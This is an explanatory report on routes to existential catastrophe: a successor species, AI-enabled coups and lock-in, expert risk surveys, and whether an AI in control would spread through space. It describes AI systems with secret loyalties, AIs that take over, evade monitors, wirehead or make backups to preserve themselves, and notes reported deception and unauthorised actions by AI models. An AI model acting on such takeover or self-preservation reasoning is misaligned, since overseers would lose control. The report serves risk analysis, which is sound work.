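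The model allows intelligence to be more likely to evolve a second time than it was the first. Other mammals already have complex cells, sexual reproduction and brains, so evolution would have to repeat only the steps that separate them from us. If one of these steps takes 50 billion years on average, the chance that it happens in the next billion is only 2 per cent, but if it takes 200 million years, the chance is more than 99 per cent. With a billion years left, MacAskill's estimate implies an average wait of less than about 1.4 billion years.

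### Whether intelligence is a hard step

Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used the dates of four such transitions (the origin of life, complex cells, sexual reproduction and human intelligence) to estimate how long they take. They began by assuming almost nothing about the average waits, which could be as short as the time a fast-growing bacterium takes to divide or many times longer than Earth's lifetime. They then updated these estimates using the fossil dates, accounting for the fact that we could only be here if every transition had happened in time.

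Snyder-Beattie and colleagues found that the expected waits probably exceed Earth's lifetime, perhaps by many orders of magnitude, largely because the dates are consistent with very long waits. Once a wait is much longer than Earth's lifetime, making it a thousand times longer barely changes what the survivors of the process would see. The result therefore depends on how much weight one initially gives to enormous waits, and they acknowledge that setting an upper limit is controversial.

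If a transition needs a particular combination of 30 changes, each equally likely to be present or absent, only about one combination in a billion will work, so the wait could be very long. Human language might have needed such a combination if the individual changes were useless on their own. Some researchers instead think that language evolved gradually because each small improvement was useful, as with the eye, which has evolved about 40 times.

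Snyder-Beattie and colleagues say that another explanation of why the transitions took so long could overturn their conclusion. Mills and colleagues suggest one, which is that there may have been no hard steps, and humans evolved late because Earth took a long time to develop suitable conditions. For example, the early atmosphere contained very little oxygen, and animals could not evolve until there was enough.

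If Mills and colleagues are right, a successor would already have the conditions it needed. But they also describe the period in which Earth can support humans as short in geological terms, so a successor might have less time than the biosphere's lifespan suggests. They say they have not disproved the hard-steps model, only proposed a testable alternative.

*The hard steps model and whole Earth-system transitions*, a defence of the older model, points out that the model neatly explains why we see no aliens. This supports the idea that some event in our history was very unlikely, but doesn't establish which one. If it was the origin of life or of complex cells, it happened before mammals evolved and would not need to happen again. In that case, MacAskill could be right that Earth would produce another civilisation even if Carter is right that civilisations are extremely rare.

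The evidence about intelligence itself is mixed. Mills and colleagues compare eight published lists of possible hard steps, all of which include the origin of *Homo sapiens*. The biologist Ernst Mayr argued that only one of about 50 billion species on Earth had evolved human-like intelligence. The astronomer Carl Sagan replied that there might be so many routes to intelligence that one was likely to succeed, even if each was improbable.

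Humans might also be unique because the first species to develop advanced technology spreads too quickly to leave room for a second. If so, our extinction would remove that obstacle. Apes, crows and dolphins can all solve difficult problems, so considerable intelligence has evolved more than once, but none of them has built a technology that improves from one generation to the next.

*Catastrophe risk can accelerate unlikely evolutionary transitions* (Snyder-Beattie and Bonsall, 2022) shows that if catastrophes can undo earlier progress, very unlikely steps may happen quickly or in clusters on the planets that complete them. Humans could therefore have evolved soon after other large-brained mammals even if the final step was hard, so the speed of our evolution doesn't settle whether another intelligent species would be likely to follow us.

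If the remaining steps are equally likely to take 200 million or 50 billion years, the chance of another intelligent species evolving is about 50 per cent. MacAskill's figure is reasonable, but it requires some confidence that human-like intelligence is not a hard step.

### Which animals survive

The more kinds of animal a disaster killed, the more evolution would have to happen again. The table shows roughly how long humans took to evolve from several starting points.

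| Most advanced survivors | Time evolution took to reach humans |
|---|---|
| Apes | 6 to 7 million years since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees |
| Small mammals | 66 million years since the dinosaurs died out |
| Simple animals | More than 500 million years |
| Single-celled life with complex cells | 1.7 to 1.9 billion years |
| Bacteria and similar simple cells | About 4 billion years |

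If only single-celled life survived, there probably wouldn't be enough time for another civilisation to evolve unless evolution went much faster than before. It might, because the atmosphere already has oxygen. If only bacteria survived, complex cells would also have to evolve again, which many researchers consider one of the hardest steps.

An engineered disease would probably leave the best prospects for a successor species, because most diseases infect a limited range of species. Apes would be at greater risk than other mammals, since they catch many human diseases. A nuclear war would starve many large animals, but small mammals might survive, as they did after the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. The powerful greenhouse gases that Vermeer's team considered could be much worse, because if the gases made the whole planet too hot for people, they might kill most other mammals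 too.

A new species would have to evolve and then build a civilisation. Over tens of millions of years, geological processes would bring some phosphorus back to the surface and form some new coal, so the species might find more resources than human survivors would after a few centuries. It could then develop nuclear weapons, engineered diseases and AI of its own. If it had a 60 per cent chance of evolving and a 50 per cent chance of surviving those dangers, its chance of reaching other stars would be 30 per cent.

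## A small group uses AI to seize lasting power

A small group could also use AI to rule everyone else instead of killing them. This would not require misaligned AI, since the systems could do exactly what their owners wanted. It would also be deliberate, unlike the loss of influence that Kulveit and colleagues describe. A few people would still control humanity's future, but almost everyone else would lose any say in it, perhaps permanently.

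### Ruling without helpers

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar made the main case for taking this risk seriously in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025). Anyone who seizes a country today needs many helpers, and they can refuse. This is one reason coups almost never happen in mature democracies. *Extreme power concentration*, an article by the careers advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, notes that other large undertakings need people too: the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon needs 1.5 million. If AI could do the work of soldiers and officials, a would-be ruler would no longer have to persuade them.

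Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three dangers, which MacAskill summarises in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025). Developers could make AI systems loyal to one leader instead of to an institution. For example, an army might train its machines to obey even illegal orders from the head of state. Someone could also give systems a secret loyalty, so that they appeared to serve a government or company while advancing one person's interests. Finally, a few people could have sole use of the most capable AI, which would give them better strategy, hacking and weapons than their opponents. Sole access would also make secret loyalties harder to find, because outsiders would have only weaker AI to search with.

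A few companies control most AI hardware. According to *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration*, Nvidia had 83 per cent of the AI chip market in the first quarter of 2026, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. But these companies compete with one another and rent out much of that capacity, so their market shares don't show that anyone is close to ruling the world.

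A small group might not need force to take power. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar imagines an America where elections continue and the candidate who offers voters the most generous benefits wins. People go along with this because they are getting richer, while a handful of oligarchs decide on foreign policy and investment and shape what everyone else believes. The 80,000 Hours article tells a similar story about a fictional company that supplies AI to a powerful government council. By 2035 the company's systems draft and evaluate most of the council's proposals and filter the information its members see, so the company's executives have no need to seize the council outright, though they could.

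A group trying to seize lasting power would face serious obstacles. Seizing one government would still leave it far from ruling the world, since no country earns more than a quarter of global income. Most powerful people today would lose from a coup and would try to stop it. A usurper would also have to trust the AI completely, because once machines had replaced the soldiers and officials, nobody would be left to help if the machines disobeyed. 80,000 Hours suggests that doubts about alignment might deter some people. A reckless usurper might go ahead anyway and lose control of the world to a misaligned AI.

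Governments could make coups harder by requiring AI to obey the law, testing it for hidden loyalties and buying military AI from several suppliers. These safeguards would be least reliable against people who already had the authority to remove them.

### Outgrowing everyone else

A group that controlled one country might come to dominate the others without fighting them. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Davidson examines how this could happen. When countries all grow at the same steady rate, their relative sizes stay the same. But if AI and robots can do all the work, a country can use its output to make more workers, who produce more output, so larger economies may grow faster. Davidson models this as

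Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's starting output, t is time and k sets how strongly growth feeds on itself. Suppose one country starts with an output of 60 and the rest of the world with 40, and they don't trade. By the time the leader's output has grown tenfold, to 600, the others have reached only 100, so the leader's share has risen from 60 to 86 per cent. By the time it has grown a hundredfold, its share is 98 per cent.

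Davidson acknowledges that most economists don't expect AI to speed up growth this much. Trade also weakens the argument, because countries that trade freely grow together as one bloc. A single country would need more than half of world output to leave the rest behind. The United States has about a quarter, though its share would rise to about 73 per cent if its output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's.

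The objection Davidson takes most seriously is that other countries could copy the leader's technology. China's DeepSeek-R1 model, for example, built on training methods that American companies had developed. Companies also want to sell their products abroad, where foreign engineers can reverse-engineer them. Davidson therefore thinks a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only if it worked hard to stop its technology from spreading. An ordinary democracy might not do this, but a group that had seized power might, and it could block sales abroad if obedient AI ran its government and economy.

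### Taking the solar system first

Resources in space might give a leader another way to dominate. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches Earth, so a country that captured even 1 per cent of the sun's output would have more than ten million times as much energy as Earth receives from sunlight. MacAskill argues in Forethought's essay that a country or company could turn a temporary lead in technology into permanent material superiority by taking resources nobody yet owns, outgrowing its rivals without attacking them.

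This depends on whether the first to arrive can take nearly everything. Davidson points out that if a country with 60 per cent of the world's economy gets only 60 per cent of the solar system, it keeps its lead but does not increase it. But a head start could matter a great deal if machines in space build more machines. Suppose two countries send up equal amounts of equipment, which doubles every year, but one starts five years earlier. Until they run out of material, the earlier country will have 32 times as much equipment as the other, or 97 per cent of the total. The later country could catch up by launching 32 times as much equipment as the first did, if it had enough rockets.

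A lead in space might not give a country lasting power. A November 2026 podcast episode, summarised in Forethought's *ForeWord* newsletter, discusses why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying. It also considers whether America could use this lead to shut rivals out of space, and whether they might respond by jamming or hacking its systems, firing lasers from the ground or attacking launch sites. A country could not build an industry in space undisturbed if its rivals were willing to destroy its launch sites. Its advantage would be much more secure once that industry could grow without supplies from Earth.

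Countries could agree in advance to limit such claims. MacAskill suggests rules that would take effect only if AI progress became extremely fast, or once the space economy reached 1 per cent of the size of Earth's. The Outer Space Treaty doesn't make clear which private uses of space resources it forbids. Any new agreement would probably have to be made before one ruler pulled far ahead, because that ruler would then have little reason to accept limits.

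### How the rule could last

Dictatorships usually end, but in *AGI and Lock-In*, Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Shulman argue that permanent rule would become plausible with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can.

They define a feature of civilisation as locked in at a particular time if its long-run outcome was seriously in doubt before then and far fewer outcomes remain reasonably likely afterwards. The feature can still change afterwards. For example, if either America or China came to dominate the world, its system of government might change many times, but which country won could still determine what futures remained likely. Values become locked in globally when powerful people and AIs hold a much narrower range of values than they might have held, and are very unlikely to adopt others.

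MacAskill summarises their mechanism in his Forethought essay on lasting effects. A regime writes a constitution in as much detail as it likes and trains an AI to enforce it. It gives the AI power over the police and armed forces, including the power to stop anyone from building machines that would disobey. It keeps copies of this AI in several places, so that no accident or attack can destroy them all. As the AIs that run the country learn and change, the regime reloads the original to check that they still have the same goals. MacAskill compares this to calling up the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton to interpret the American constitution, instead of asking the Supreme Court.

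Madison's ghost would know what the framers intended, but not what they would have thought about satellites or the internet. An original copy could similarly misjudge a situation its makers never imagined, and teaching it about the new world might change its goals. The scheme also requires the regime to have solved alignment.

Rulers might not have to die. MacAskill imagines Stalin in the 1950s copying his mind into a computer, or training an AI to imitate him closely, and then filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Medicine might also stop biological rulers from ageing. An immortal ruler could still change their views, but rulers may eventually be able to alter their own minds so that no evidence or argument could change a chosen belief.

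A regime could also design its successors and its subjects. MacAskill thinks a population designed to approve of its rulers is more likely than the dictatorship people usually picture, in which most citizens secretly hate the government. Such a regime wouldn't need to spy on anyone. Values could become fixed this way even without a dictator, if each generation made sure the next shared its morals. That could prevent moral progress, which may depend on young people growing up to disagree with their parents.

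Almost nothing that past rulers did has had a lasting influence of this kind. MacAskill argues that history could still settle, as a roulette ball does after moving unpredictably. Regimes have changed because rulers died, their heirs had other ideas, new technology upset the balance of power, or rivals attacked. AI could remove the first two causes. The third would fade as people ran out of important things to invent, and the fourth would disappear if one government ruled everywhere.

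This explains how stability could become possible, but nobody has observed a society that stable. Holden Karnofsky, who has argued that AI could make this the most important century in history, calls lock-in one of the weakest parts of his case in Cold Takes' *Weak point in "most important century"*, and describes his discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He relied on informal notes by Riedel, who later wrote the fuller account with Finnveden and Shulman.

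Rulers could make their power permanent in stages. If they could hold on for 10 years, they could use that time to secure the next 20, and those 20 years to secure another 40. MacAskill calls this "lock-in escape velocity". It works only if the risk of collapse falls quickly from one period to the next. If the risk stayed at 10 per cent in every period, the regime would have only about a 4 per cent chance of lasting through 30 periods, which add up to more than ten billion years. If the risk started at 10 per cent but halved each period, the regime would have about an 81 per cent chance of lasting forever.

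Even a regime that eventually fell could have a permanent effect if it settled space first. A regime with a 1 in 10,000 chance of collapsing each year would probably last several thousand years. That could be long enough to send probes to every reachable galaxy, carrying AI that enforced the regime's constitution. The probes MacAskill describes would build radio telescopes to receive instructions from home, so a later government might be able to redirect them, but only if the old one had left them programmed to accept new orders.

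### When a dictatorship is an existential catastrophe

A regime like this could probably expand as far as any other civilisation from Earth, because it would have advanced AI, a working economy and nobody to stop it. The loss would therefore depend on what it did with the galaxies it reached.

A dictatorship could be horrific without being an existential catastrophe if it ended before anyone settled other stars and the survivors could still build a good society. Even if it lasted a million years, the delay would put very few galaxies out of reach.

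A lasting regime that filled space with suffering would clearly be an existential catastrophe, and might be worse than extinction. MacAskill thinks that people who seize power are unusually likely to be sadistic, narcissistic, manipulative or psychopathic, so an extremely cruel future is more likely under them than under an average person. 80,000 Hours gives the example of the Khmer Rouge, who murdered about a quarter of all Cambodians in four years. A ruler who permanently prevented expansion into space, or used the galaxies for something worthless, would also destroy most of humanity's potential.

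It is harder to judge how bad lasting rule by a fairly decent person would be. 80,000 Hours lists some reasons for hope but doesn't find them very convincing. AI could make everyone rich if the ruler allowed it, and a regime that nobody could overthrow would have less reason to silence or torture its critics. Someone might also take power reluctantly, to stop others from racing to build dangerous AI. But even a kind ruler might never question their own beliefs, and 80,000 Hours asks readers to imagine that the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians had become permanent policy.

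How much a lasting seizure of power would matter depends on how easily a future can lose most of its possible value. If many different societies of happy people would be about equally good, a kind ruler who filled the galaxies with them might lose little of that value, and the seizure would be an injustice but not an existential catastrophe. But if the best futures depend on moral discoveries that nobody has made yet, a ruler who stopped looking for them could lose nearly all of the possible value.

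The ruler might also give up power, or think carefully about what to do with it. MacAskill considers careful reflection less likely under a dictator, who would never have to listen to opposing views. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a dictator steps down in time for humanity to achieve the best possible future, and that otherwise the future is only a fifth as good. The expected value of the future is then 28 per cent of the value of the best one. Whether the coup itself was an existential catastrophe depends on whether we count lost potential or lost expected value, the question Greaves raises.

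In Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), Davidson even suggests that a human dictator might use the future less well than an AI that had seized power. Evolution often favoured selfishness and cruelty in people, whereas developers try to reward AI only for good behaviour. An AI would also be less likely to want revenge. But we know that most people value happiness, love and friendship, and we know much less about what a future AI would value. An AI takeover would also show that the AI's training had failed in at least one important way.

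In what Forethought calls a rough research note, Davidson leans towards thinking that an AI takeover would be less bad than a takeover by a small group of people. Much of his argument rests on how kind and honest the AI models of the time seemed. He warned that later models might learn more from automated tasks that reward success and less from training in kindness. In 2026, developers reported deception and unauthorised actions by AI models, which makes his warning harder to dismiss.

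## Which pathway is most likely

AI has never caused an existential catastrophe, so the main evidence about which pathway is most likely is what experts expect. Researchers have surveyed experts on how likely such a catastrophe is and, less often, on which pathway would be the cause if one happened.

### How specialists divided the risk

In August 2020, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett sent a survey to 135 researchers in AI safety and governance, and 75 replied (*Survey on AI existential risk scenarios*, 2021). Respondents were asked to assume that AI had caused an existential catastrophe and to estimate the probability of each of five scenarios and of "other scenarios".

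| Scenario | What happens |
|---|---|
| Superintelligence | One AI with hostile goals quickly becomes able to dominate the world |
| Influence-seeking systems | Many AIs, accidentally trained to seek influence, fail catastrophically, and people die out or lose all influence |
| Easy-to-measure goals | AIs pursue measurable targets instead of what people care about, and people permanently lose some influence |
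| War | People fight a war that would not have been an existential catastrophe without AI |
| Misuse | Someone deliberately uses AI to cause the catastrophe, outside such a war |

The second and third scenarios come from the two halves of Christiano's essay on failure.

The median probability was between 10 and 12.5 per cent for each of the five scenarios and 20 per cent for "other". But individual respondents disagreed sharply. Nearly two-thirds gave at least three of the scenarios a probability of 10 per cent or less, and every scenario had at least one respondent who gave it 70 per cent or more. Confidence was low, with a median of 2 on a scale from 0 (answers picked at random) to 6 (as certain as one is about the odds of a fair die).

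The median respondent gave a combined probability of 50 per cent to the first three scenarios, in which misaligned AI ends up in control. Specialists therefore typically attributed the other half of the risk to war, misuse and other causes.

The survey's categories overlap. Christiano expected a sudden failure of AI systems to begin during a crisis such as a war, so a respondent could have counted his scenario under two categories. A commenter pointed out that the definition seemed to include a nuclear war that a well-aligned AI would have prevented if anyone had built it in time, and one respondent remembered being unsure whether to count such cases. Clarke and colleagues accept that the scenarios were not cleanly separated and advise treating the results cautiously. The survey also had no separate option for a small group seizing lasting power, which respondents could have put under "misuse"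 or "other".

All the respondents worked on AI safety or governance, and people who think the danger is small rarely choose that career. This selection bias matters less here than in most surveys, because respondents had to assume that a catastrophe had happened. The survey's age is a bigger problem. Sixty-nine per cent of respondents had lowered their estimate for the single-superintelligence scenario since entering the field, but they answered before the rapid progress of the past few years.

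### How likely any catastrophe is

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, surveys people who have published in leading AI conferences and journals, whatever they work on. In 2023 it asked them how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). A minority of very high estimates pulled the mean up.

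AI Impacts ran the survey again in December 2024 and published the results in 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. The median rose from 5 to 10 per cent, according to Globaia's *How It Could Go*. People tend to answer in round numbers, so a fairly small change in opinion can move the median that far.

Wording also makes a difference. In 2023, AI Impacts asked some researchers only about catastrophes caused by people's inability to control advanced AI. Their median estimate was 10 per cent, twice the median for catastrophes from AI of any kind, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods. A narrower event can't be more likely than a broader one that includes it, so the wording or the choice of respondents must have affected the answers. Only about 15 per cent of the people invited took part that year, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023).

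In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters, people with an exceptional record of predicting world events, tried to persuade one another.

| Who answered | Outcome | Deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 5% |
| AI researchers, December 2024 | Extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment | None | 10% |
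| AI experts in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 3% |
| Superforecasters in the tournament | Extinction caused by AI | 2100 | 0.38% |

The AI experts and the AI researchers may disagree less than it appears from these numbers, because people could be disempowered without anyone dying. If takeover were the only route to extinction, and people died out in about a quarter of AI takeovers, as Greenblatt estimates, a 3 per cent chance of extinction would imply a 12 per cent chance of takeover. The superforecasters' figure would imply only 1.5 per cent, so they do disagree with the others about takeover.

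Even the superforecasters' estimate is not negligible. Globaia converts it into a risk of about 1 in 20,000 a year, which is half the risk that regulators tolerate for the failure of a single dam (1 in 10,000 a year). The AI experts' estimate is equivalent to about 1 in 2,500 a year.

However, people are poor at expressing such small risks. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the chance of human extinction by 2100 as a percentage, the median answer was 5 per cent, but when it asked for the chance as "one in X", the median was about one in 15 million.

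Both groups underestimated how fast AI would improve at mathematics. In 2025, AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, earlier than either group had expected.

Forecasters who misjudged how fast AI would progress didn't necessarily misjudge its danger, though. If someone expected very powerful AI in 2060 and it arrives in 2030, both dates are well before 2100. Such mistakes count most against forecasters who gave a low risk because they doubted that such AI would arrive this century.

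### Newer panels and public warnings

In a more recent study covering a wider range of harms, researchers at the University of Queensland and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) questioned 272 experts anonymously over three rounds. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports that the experts gave 18 of 24 risks at least a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 without further precautions. With practical, affordable precautions, five risks stayed above 10 per cent, including weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous AI capabilities and the centralisation of power.

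These catastrophes could be far less severe than existential ones. The University of Queensland's *Global experts assess risk of AI catastrophes* (2026) gives the threshold as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or a global collapse of democracy and civil rights. Hurricane Katrina would have met the financial threshold. The panel therefore provides better evidence that experts take misuse and concentrated power seriously than about humanity's chances of survival.

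Some prominent researchers have given far higher or lower estimates. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates from 99.9 per cent, by the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, to less than 0.01 per cent, by the AI pioneer Yann LeCun. But some of these estimates are for extinction, and others are for permanent disempowerment or a broader existential catastrophe.

Several researchers at AI companies have recently become more worried, or more willing to say so. Christiano, who now works at Anthropic, sees a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", as Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 per cent or more, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite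 safety risk*. These researchers know the technology well, but those who speak out are not a representative sample of their colleagues.

RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes thousands of free-text answers in which researchers could name any worry. Most were about social problems more immediate than extinction. This need not conflict with the other surveys, because someone who thinks AI has a 5 per cent chance of ending humanity may still worry more about harms that are already happening.

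### The case for low risk

Sceptics can accept that AI might be dangerous and still think a catastrophe very unlikely, because several things would have to go wrong. In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive. Scientific barriers could stop AI from becoming powerful enough to destroy us, or people could ban the research. If very powerful AI did arrive, its goals might not lead it to destroy humanity, or people might reliably detect and disable any system that tried.

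Only one of these four has to work. Suppose each has a two-thirds chance of saving us even if the ones before it have failed. The chance that all four fail is then (1/3)⁴, or about 1.2 per cent. If each chance is instead 90 per cent, the risk is 1 in 10,000, roughly LeCun's figure.

This argument is strong if the four protections are both reliable and independent, but Cappelen and colleagues doubt that they are reliable. Millions of AIs no cleverer than people could be dangerous if they ran much of the economy and the armed forces, even if, as some sceptics say, intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep rising. Other sceptics say that larger language models will never learn to plan, but GPT-6 Astra can already hack well-protected systems by itself, which is evidence against that claim.

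A ban might have to last for thousands of years, and every country would be tempted to break it. However, more than half of the AI researchers in a recent survey favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). Their support would make a ban easier to negotiate, but countries would still gain an advantage by breaking it.

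Cappelen and colleagues expect the goals of powerful AI to conflict with ours, because resources are scarce and people plan to keep AI under control. Detection would have to become more reliable as AI became more capable. If monitors caught 99.9 per cent of takeover attempts, the chance that at least one of 1,000 attempts got past them would still be 63 per cent. But in practice, people would learn from the attempts they caught, and an undetected attempt might still fail.

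The protections are unlikely to be independent. A race between countries would bring more money into AI research, make a ban harder to agree on and leave less time for safety work. Suppose there is an even chance of such a race, and that each protection fails 60 per cent of the time during one but only 7 per cent of the time otherwise. Each still fails about a third of the time on average, but the chance that all four fail is 6.5 per cent, compared with 1.2 per cent if they failed independently.

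Sceptics also doubt the stories about how extinction would happen. Critics quoted in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* complained that AI Impacts asked for the probability of extinction without naming any mechanism. RAND's difficulty in finding a way AI could kill everyone supports this doubt. That difficulty is a good reason to think extinction is less likely than a catastrophe of any kind, but it has little bearing on how likely disempowerment is.

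The sceptical case is therefore strongest against high estimates of extinction in the next few decades. It does not justify confidence that the total risk is below 1 per cent, because such confidence would require great faith in at least one protection that nobody has yet tested against very powerful AI.

### Why speed favours sudden pathways

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, shortened its timelines in November 2026. In the scenario, AI takes over AI research during 2027, and superintelligence follows within months.

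At anything like that pace, the slow pathways would have less time to happen before a sudden takeover. Gradual disempowerment would probably take more than a year or two, since most institutions still rely on human workers. There would also be little time to solve alignment, so faster progress makes a sudden takeover more likely as well as earlier.

An example with invented numbers shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that society has a 0.5 per cent chance of slipping into permanent disempowerment in each year before superhuman AI arrives. Suppose also that the arrival itself carries a 10 per cent chance of takeover if people have had 20 years to prepare, and a 20 per cent chance if they have had two.

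| Years until superhuman AI | Slow catastrophe | Sudden takeover | Slow share of total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 9.5% | 9.0% | 51% |
| 2 | 1.0% | 19.8% | 5% |

This exaggerates the change, because people could still lose their influence gradually after superhuman AI arrived. If AI obeyed its owners but no longer depended on anyone else's work, that gradual loss might even begin in earnest then.

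A sudden catastrophe could involve more than one AI, because several companies now have similarly advanced systems, which could escape control at about the same time. Fast progress would also help a small group of people seize power, since a company could have sole use of far better AI before governments had agreed on safeguards.

The effect on war and engineered disease is harder to predict. Fear of a rival's AI would give a country more reason to attack early. Software may also improve much faster than robots, which would lengthen the period when AI could help someone make a terrible weapon but could not survive without us. That period would be short if robots improved quickly too.

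Overall, the evidence points to a fairly sudden loss of control to misaligned AI as the most likely pathway, though not by a wide margin. It accounted for a large part of the risk in the 2020 survey, and the recent misbehaviour of AI models and shorter timelines have strengthened the case for it. Nobody has good evidence on whether one system or many would be responsible. A seizure of power by a small group is the hardest pathway to rank, because no survey described here includes an estimate of its share of existential risk.

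### What happens the day after

None of these surveys asked what would remain after a catastrophe. AI Impacts combined extinction and disempowerment in one question, so a researcher who answered 10 per cent might have imagined machines spreading across the galaxy, a comfortable but powerless humanity, or an empty planet. The tournament's question about extinction, by contrast, excluded every future in which AI took over but let people live.

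Clarke and colleagues came closest, because their scenarios at least describe who or what causes the catastrophe. But a war could leave survivors, self-sufficient machines or neither. Even for superintelligence, they specified only that the future would contain very little of what we value. Respondents did not have to say whether the AI would stay on Earth or leave for other stars.

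## Whether AI left in control would spread through space and shut others out

If a catastrophe left AI in control of Earth, the future of the reachable universe would depend on what the AI did next. It might turn galaxies into whatever it valued, or it might never leave Earth. It could also spread without shutting others out, by sending small probes to other stars and leaving almost everything there untouched.

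### Why an AI would leave Earth

An AI would have the clearest reason to expand if its goal were open-ended, so that it could always achieve more with more matter and energy. It would soon outgrow Earth. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, think an economy run entirely by AI could grow by 20 to 30 per cent a year. People now use energy at about one six-thousandth of the rate at which Earth absorbs sunlight. If energy use grew by 30 per cent a year, with the extra energy coming from sources such as nuclear fusion, the waste heat would equal the absorbed sunlight after about 33 years, and Earth's surface would be more than 50°C hotter. To keep growing, the AI would have to move its industry into space within decades.

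A modest goal could also give an AI a reason to expand. Suppose it only wanted to preserve a library. One disaster could destroy every copy near the sun, so the library would be safer with copies around other stars. According to Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, sending such backups is rational if

pV > c

where p is the chance of a disaster that would destroy everything in one place, V is the value of what the backups would save, and c is their cost as a share of the civilisation's energy.

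An AI able to take over a planet could easily supply the energy needed to send probes to other stars. A 10-kilogram probe moving at 1 per cent of light speed carries 4.5 × 10¹³ joules, about as much energy as the sunlight that falls on a square kilometre of collectors near Earth in nine hours. If the AI launched one probe a year, it could reach the roughly 10,000 star systems within 100 light years in less than 20,000 years.

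An AI left in control would have reason to spread quickly if it expected rivals, because any star system it left empty could become a base for aliens or for another AI from Earth. If whoever arrives first can hold a system indefinitely, such an AI would gain by claiming stars it had no immediate use for.

### Goals that stop short of the stars

Ivliev was partly replying to the astronomer Sergey Popov, who argued in 2026 that people dream of settling the galaxy mainly for prestige and romance, and that rational AI would drop the idea. Martin Rees and Mario Livio made a related argument in Scientific American in 2024. They argued that natural selection favours living things that compete and spread but need not shape machines, so machines might have no urge to expand.

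Ivliev answers that backups have nothing to do with prestige, and that it is hard to believe every advanced civilisation would refuse to make them. Even if most stayed at home, one that left could spread across a large region. Natural selection might also return, since the AIs that copied themselves most would become the most common.

These replies work well when there are many civilisations or many competing AIs, but they are much weaker when a single AI controls Earth. Whether it expanded into space would then depend on its goals, because nobody else would be there to expand if it decided not to.

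Those goals might favour the near future. In Growiec and Prettner's model, the AI gives less weight to later rewards. If it discounted them by 1 per cent a year, a reward from the nearest star, 42 years away at a tenth of light speed, would keep about two-thirds of its value. A reward from the Andromeda galaxy, 2.5 million light years away, would be worth practically nothing. Such an AI might still cross the Milky Way in short steps, because the AI at each new settlement would face the same choice about the next star. It couldn't cross the gaps between large galaxies this way, so it would leave nearly all of the other 20 billion reachable galaxies open to others.

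An AI might also have a goal it could finish, such as completing one project without interruption, but an AI with such limited goals would be less likely to take over. AIs that did take over would tend to have large, lasting goals, and AIs with such goals are also the most likely to expand.

AI could have reasons to spread through space even if, as some writers expect of advanced minds, it concentrated on building ever denser computers or lay dormant until the universe was colder and computing took less energy. In either case it could benefit from backups elsewhere, and a dormant AI would have a reason to secure its fuel before someone else used it.

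### Machines that stop working

An AI might want to expand but be unable to survive long enough. Dougan (2026), in *Observations concerning the extinction of humanity and exocivilizations*, argues that falling birth rates could end humanity and that its machines, still mere tools, would then stop. He suggests that we see no machines colonising the galaxy because machines never become conscious. But a machine could mine metal, make spare parts and replace itself without being conscious if it could do every job on which it depends.

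AI could not spread through space with today's machines. Ivliev notes that people have built nothing that can repair or copy itself in space without supplies from Earth, and guesses that this is 50 to 200 years away. Companies have started on some of the parts. In June 2026, SpaceX unveiled a design for a data-centre satellite and plans for up to a million of them. An AI that took over before a self-sustaining space industry existed would only have to keep itself running on Earth until it could leave.

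An AI could also break down after gaining control. Growiec and Prettner describe an AI that rewires itself to receive unlimited reward without doing anything, which researchers call wireheading. They also consider one that expects the future to be worse than nothing and switches itself off. Any survivors who had relied on the AI would have to rebuild with their own labour and might fall back to a primitive state.

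A wireheading AI could still be harmful. If it cared about how long the reward lasted, it would have the same reason as the AI with the library to protect itself and make backups.

### Training an AI to stay at home

Developers might try to give early AI systems a preference against colonising space. Maxime Riché proposed this in 2025 in *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations*, as part of a "Plan B" for AI safety. If alignment failed, the AI might still ruin Earth, but it would leave the rest of the universe to others. If alignment succeeded and the AI let people correct its goals, they could remove the preference.

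The plan has to work when the rest of the training has failed. It might, because developers could manage to instil one simple aversion even if they couldn't instil all of human morality. But they could not test the aversion properly, since no AI they trained would be in a position to colonise anything. An AI that also acquired other goals might build a successor without the aversion.

The exact wording of the preference would matter too. An AI that wanted to avoid colonising space itself would stay at home, but one that wanted nobody to colonise space might send out probes to stop aliens from doing so, which would defeat the purpose of the plan.

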